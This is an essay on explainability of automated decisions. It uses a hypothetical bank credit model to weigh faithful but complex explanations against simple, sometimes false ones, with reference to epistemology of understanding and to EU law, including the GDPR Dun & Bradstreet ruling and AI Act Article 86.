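Bounded factivity is the less helpful of the two principles here. It deals with errors in how an explanation describes a model, and its supporters have not yet said how to measure whether an explanation stays within its limits. Even an explanation without such errors would leave open whether the world works as the model does, as the loan committee showed. The empirical checks connect the explanation to the world. In the diabetes study, the finding about distance would stand even if the explanations that prompted it were unfaithful to the model. But the finding does not show whether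 the fat cells harm the islets, and researchers would have to experiment on the cells to learn that.

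## Which value should give way when they conflict?

The diabetes researchers could measure the tissue themselves, so an unfaithful explanation of their network would have done them little harm. A person who is refused a loan usually cannot check the bank's explanation, and she may not understand one that is entirely faithful.

Suppose the bank replaces the toy model with one that scores each applicant on ten facts. The model adds up 40 terms, 10 for single facts and 30 for pairs of facts, and the bank approves anyone who reaches 100 points. Dana scores 92. The bank could send her all 40 terms with her own numbers filled in, which would be complete and faithful. But each fact appears in seven terms on average (its own and 30 × 2/10 = 6 of the pairs), so she would have to find and combine several terms to see how any one fact affected her score.

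The bank could instead send one line, "With debts below 40 per cent of your income, you would have got the loan." High debts take 12 points off an applicant's score, so this is true of Dana. But one of the pair terms adds back 6 points for people who have both high debts and a mortgage. Emil also scores 92 and has a mortgage. If he cut his debts, he would gain 12 points but lose those 6, and the bank would refuse him again with a score of 98. If one in ten of the people in this position has a mortgage, the line is true for the other nine. It is useful even though it is false as a general rule about these people, because the true alternative is a set of 40 terms that is very hard to grasp.

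### Does truth come first?

In *Understanding and veritism*, Pritchard (2024) defends veritism, the claim that truth is the fundamental epistemic good. On this view, knowledge, justified belief and understanding get their epistemic value from their relation to truth. Almost all epistemologists accepted veritism a generation ago, but most now reject it.

One reason is the popularity of another idea, that the proper goal of inquiry is understanding. Suppose someone gets the right answer to a question from an expert and knows that it is right, but can't make sense of it. It seems that she should keep asking, although she could stop if truth were all that mattered. Pritchard replies that the two ideas are compatible, because anyone who cares about the truth in the right way will also want to understand it. So a veritist of his kind would not think Dana should be satisfied with 40 true terms.

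Other philosophers value understanding for itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* distinguishes final value, which a thing has for its own sake, from instrumental value, which it has because it leads to something else of value. Money has only instrumental value, while health has both kinds. According to the article, it is natural to rank understanding above knowledge and true belief, but philosophers disagree about whether understanding is more valuable and, if so, why.

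A third view is that interpretability is only a means. Maya Krishnan defends this view in "Against Interpretability" (2020), arguing that people can often reach the same ends in other ways. Grote takes a related position on medicine in "The Allure of Simplicity", arguing that opacity is a problem insofar as it may prevent a model from working in new settings or prevent doctors from making good decisions with it. A hospital can check whether a model works in new settings by testing it on patients from elsewhere.

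| What comes first | The one-line rule (false but useful) | The 40 terms (true but hard to grasp) |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Defective, though it may lead people to true beliefs | Worth having, but no reason to stop asking |
| Understanding | Valuable if a falsehood can give understanding | Worth little until someone grasps them |
| Neither, since both are means | Good enough wherever it does the job | Worth sending only if someone can use them |

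Even if understanding comes first, whether the bank may send the rule depends on whether a false account can give understanding. Pritchard and Elgin disagree about this.

The third view gives clearer advice, but it depends on truth more than it first appears to. Only a faithful explanation helps Dana contest a decision. If the bank blames her debts when something else was responsible, she can prove that her debts are low and still get the same answer.

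A value can also give way by being overridden or undermined, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with two patients. One goes to hospital with a dislocated shoulder and catches meningitis in the waiting room. The repair to his shoulder was still worth something, but the infection overrides it. The other has an annual check-up although she has become immune to every illness. Its value is undermined because it does her no medical good.

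If neither Dana nor anyone helping her can use the 40 terms, the terms' value to her is undermined, and she loses nothing when the bank leaves them out. If the bank sends Emil the one-line reason, it overrides the value of truth for the sake of simplicity, and he loses something even if the bank is right that simple letters are better on the whole.

### Which explanation serves which job?

A developer debugging the model needs the 40 terms. She can read them one at a time, without holding them all in her head, and she would probably stop at the bonus for people with high debts and a mortgage to ask whether the data support it. The one-line reason doesn't reveal that the bonus exists. If she learned that the line fails for one applicant in ten, she would still have to look for the cause.

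An auditor looking for discrimination also needs the 40 terms. Suppose another term takes 4 points from people in districts where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. Moving house would raise the score of someone in Dana's position only from 92 to 96, so her district could not appear in a truthful letter about a single change that would have got her the loan. But those 4 points decide the outcome for everyone in these districts who scores between 96 and 99. An auditor could read a thousand letters to people on 92 points without learning that the term existed. She could find the problem without any explanation, by comparing refusals across districts, which is the kind of alternative Krishnan recommends. She could then use the 40 terms to work out what to remove.

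Neither explanation is much use for contesting the decision. Suppose the bank wrongly recorded that Dana missed a payment last year. The line about debts leaves this out, and the 40 terms include it only as a number that affects several of them. A list of the ten facts the bank holds about her would help. It is much shorter than the model, and she can check it against her own records.

A one-line explanation may be all Dana needs to change the outcome next time. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates points out that a traveller with a true belief about the road to Larisa will get there as surely as one who knows the way. Similarly, Dana can cut her debts and get the loan without understanding anything else about the model, provided the bank has not changed it by the time she applies again.

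The bank's advice is wrong for Emil. If 1,000 people in his position each followed it and paid off £3,000, 100 of them would spend £300,000 between them and be refused again. The bank could easily prevent this by running each applicant's file through the model with lower debts before sending the letter. Emil would then get a different reason, and every letter would be true. A rule that holds nine times in ten is worth tolerating only when nobody can check the individual case, such as in a leaflet for people who have not applied yet, and there the bank can add the word "usually".

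### One letter, three purposes

In 2017 Sandra Wachter and others proposed counterfactual explanations as a way to explain automated decisions without revealing the system's internal workings. They intended these explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a different result. Even a true explanation can serve one of these purposes and fail another.

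Suppose the bank tries changes to Dana's file and finds three that would each have got her the loan. The gains include the effects on every term.

| Change | Points gained | New score | What it is best for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A credit history of ten years instead of two | 15 | 107 | Understanding the refusal, since this cost her most |
| Debts below 40 per cent of income | 12 | 104 | Getting a loan next time |
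| No missed payment on file | 9 | 101 | Contesting the refusal, since the record is wrong |

If the bank mentions only her credit history, Dana learns the main reason for the refusal but can do nothing about it for eight years. If it mentions only her debts, she may spend £3,000 on a problem she could have solved with a phone call. The line about the missed payment would help her most, but the bank can't know that because it assumes its records are correct. A method that reports only changes an applicant can make would leave this line out, because nobody can change whether a past bill was paid on time.

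The bank should therefore send all three. Together they are far easier to read than 40 terms, and none of them is false. So for questions about a single decision, completeness can usually give way instead of truth or understanding. If dozens of changes would have reversed the decision, the bank can ask the applicant what she wants the explanation for.

### Who decides how much to leave out?

Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, argues that non-epistemic values such as fairness and safety help determine how much of a problem opacity is. They do so when people decide whether to accept a model, use it to explain something, or judge whether someone has understood.

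Her example of accepting a model is the pneumonia network. Its developers assumed that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. If that is wrong, someone could die, so the assumption needs strong evidence.

To show how values affect explanation, Sullivan compares COMPAS, which courts consult in parole decisions, with an imaginary model that selects patients for extra cancer screening. Both models are secret and opaque, and both use people's postcodes. Suppose that people in a certain area really are more likely to be arrested, because of how the police work there, and more likely to get cancer, because of an old toxic waste site. A doctor can reasonably tell a patient that she needs screening because people in her area get this cancer more often. If a judge denies parole because people in the prisoner's area are often arrested, the statistic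 is equally true, but the prisoner can reply that what matters is what he himself would do. Sullivan adds that a doctor might well base a decision on what worked for a patient's identical twin, but a judge could not justify a sentence by what the prisoner's twin did.

Fairness, rather than truth or understanding, accounts for the difference, because the two explanations are equally faithful and equally easy to follow. Fairness also affects how much people need to know about the model. Using race to predict melanoma may be good medicine, while using it in sentencing is unjust and, in the United States, illegal. The court therefore has to find out whether COMPAS relies on race or on stand-ins for it, so opacity that a clinic could tolerate is a serious obstacle for the court.

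Sullivan also points out that some explanations have no epistemic purpose. Amazon, for example, tells shoppers that it is recommending a product because people who bought one thing also bought another. If the aim is to make shoppers trust the site or buy more, the company can measure its success directly, and it makes no difference whether the explanation is faithful. By that standard, the general facts about traffic that persuaded people to take a slower route would count as an excellent explanation. Sullivan leaves open what purpose explanations like Amazon's ought to have. The question is important, since a shopper who reads "because" will take what follows as a reason, whatever the company intended.

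Finally, she claims that whether someone counts as understanding depends partly on the stakes. She measures understanding by how many what-if questions a person can answer, and suggests that the number required rises with how serious a mistake would be. "Users like you also enjoyed this article" may be enough for someone to understand a news recommendation, but a similar sentence is not enough when a site recommends a doctor.

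She applies this to two people who use the same website to look for a flat. Thijs has six months to find one and no reason to expect discrimination. Zoe needs one quickly, and she knows that such systems sometimes filter by race or nationality. Both see listings chosen for "users like you". According to Sullivan, Zoe has to know more than Thijs about what makes another user similar to her to understand why she sees these listings.

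It sounds odd to say that two people with identical information could differ in whether they understand. It is simpler to say that they understand equally well, but Zoe also needs to know whether the site is using her nationality. Thijs doesn't know that either, but he doesn't need to. On both descriptions, the stakes determine how much an explanation has to include, so the website owes Zoe more detail than it owes Thijs. But it still may not tell Thijs something false because he has less to lose.

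### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, notes that her credit score was in fact good. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court found that this did not let her understand how the agency had arrived at her score.

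Another court, in Vienna, then appointed an expert to help decide what the agency must disclose. The expert's list included the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. This is close to sending Dana the 40 terms and enough other cases to test them.

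The Court of Justice of the EU required the explanation to be both faithful and intelligible. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used and how. A merely plausible story would not meet the requirement of faithfulness. To be intelligible, the explanation must be more than the algorithm itself or, according to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, a detailed description of every step. The Court suggests that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result, which is what a counterfactual explanation does.

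On this reading, neither of the bank's original options would be lawful if it sent nothing else. The 40 terms are not intelligible. The one-line reason is false in Emil's case, and even in Dana's it leaves out nine of the ten facts the bank used. A letter that listed the ten facts, explained roughly how each had counted and gave the three changes would come much closer to being lawful.

The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket exclusion for trade secrets. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access to their data where this would reveal one. A company that claims secrecy must now show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Secrecy can therefore sometimes override a person's interest in a fuller explanation, but the company does not make that decision. The procedure could also help to protect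 truth, because a regulator who has seen the formula can check whether the simple letter matches it.

The EU's AI Act adds a second right. Its *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that people consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies to most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, which include judging people's creditworthiness, according to the trade body Leaseurope. The duty to explain falls on whoever uses the system, such as a bank, not on the company that built it.

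"Clear" requires the explanation to be intelligible, and "main elements" allows the bank to leave out the rest. Unlike the Court's ruling, the article does not expressly require truth. But an explanation of a system's role is a statement of fact, and it is hard to see how a false one could be meaningful. The article also reaches further than the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions because, as the compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out, it covers decisions a person made based on a system's output.

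It is less clear when people can use this right. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the main rules for listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, so on the wording alone the right has applied since August. However, the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk, and a bank might argue that until they apply, no system counts as high-risk and the right does not yet cover any.

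The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that were in use before the postponed rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private bank that keeps its present model unchanged might therefore never have to explain it under Article 86, although a court could read these provisions differently. Dana can rely on the GDPR now if the bank refused her by computer without any human involvement, but her position is much less certain if a loan officer made the decision after looking at her score.
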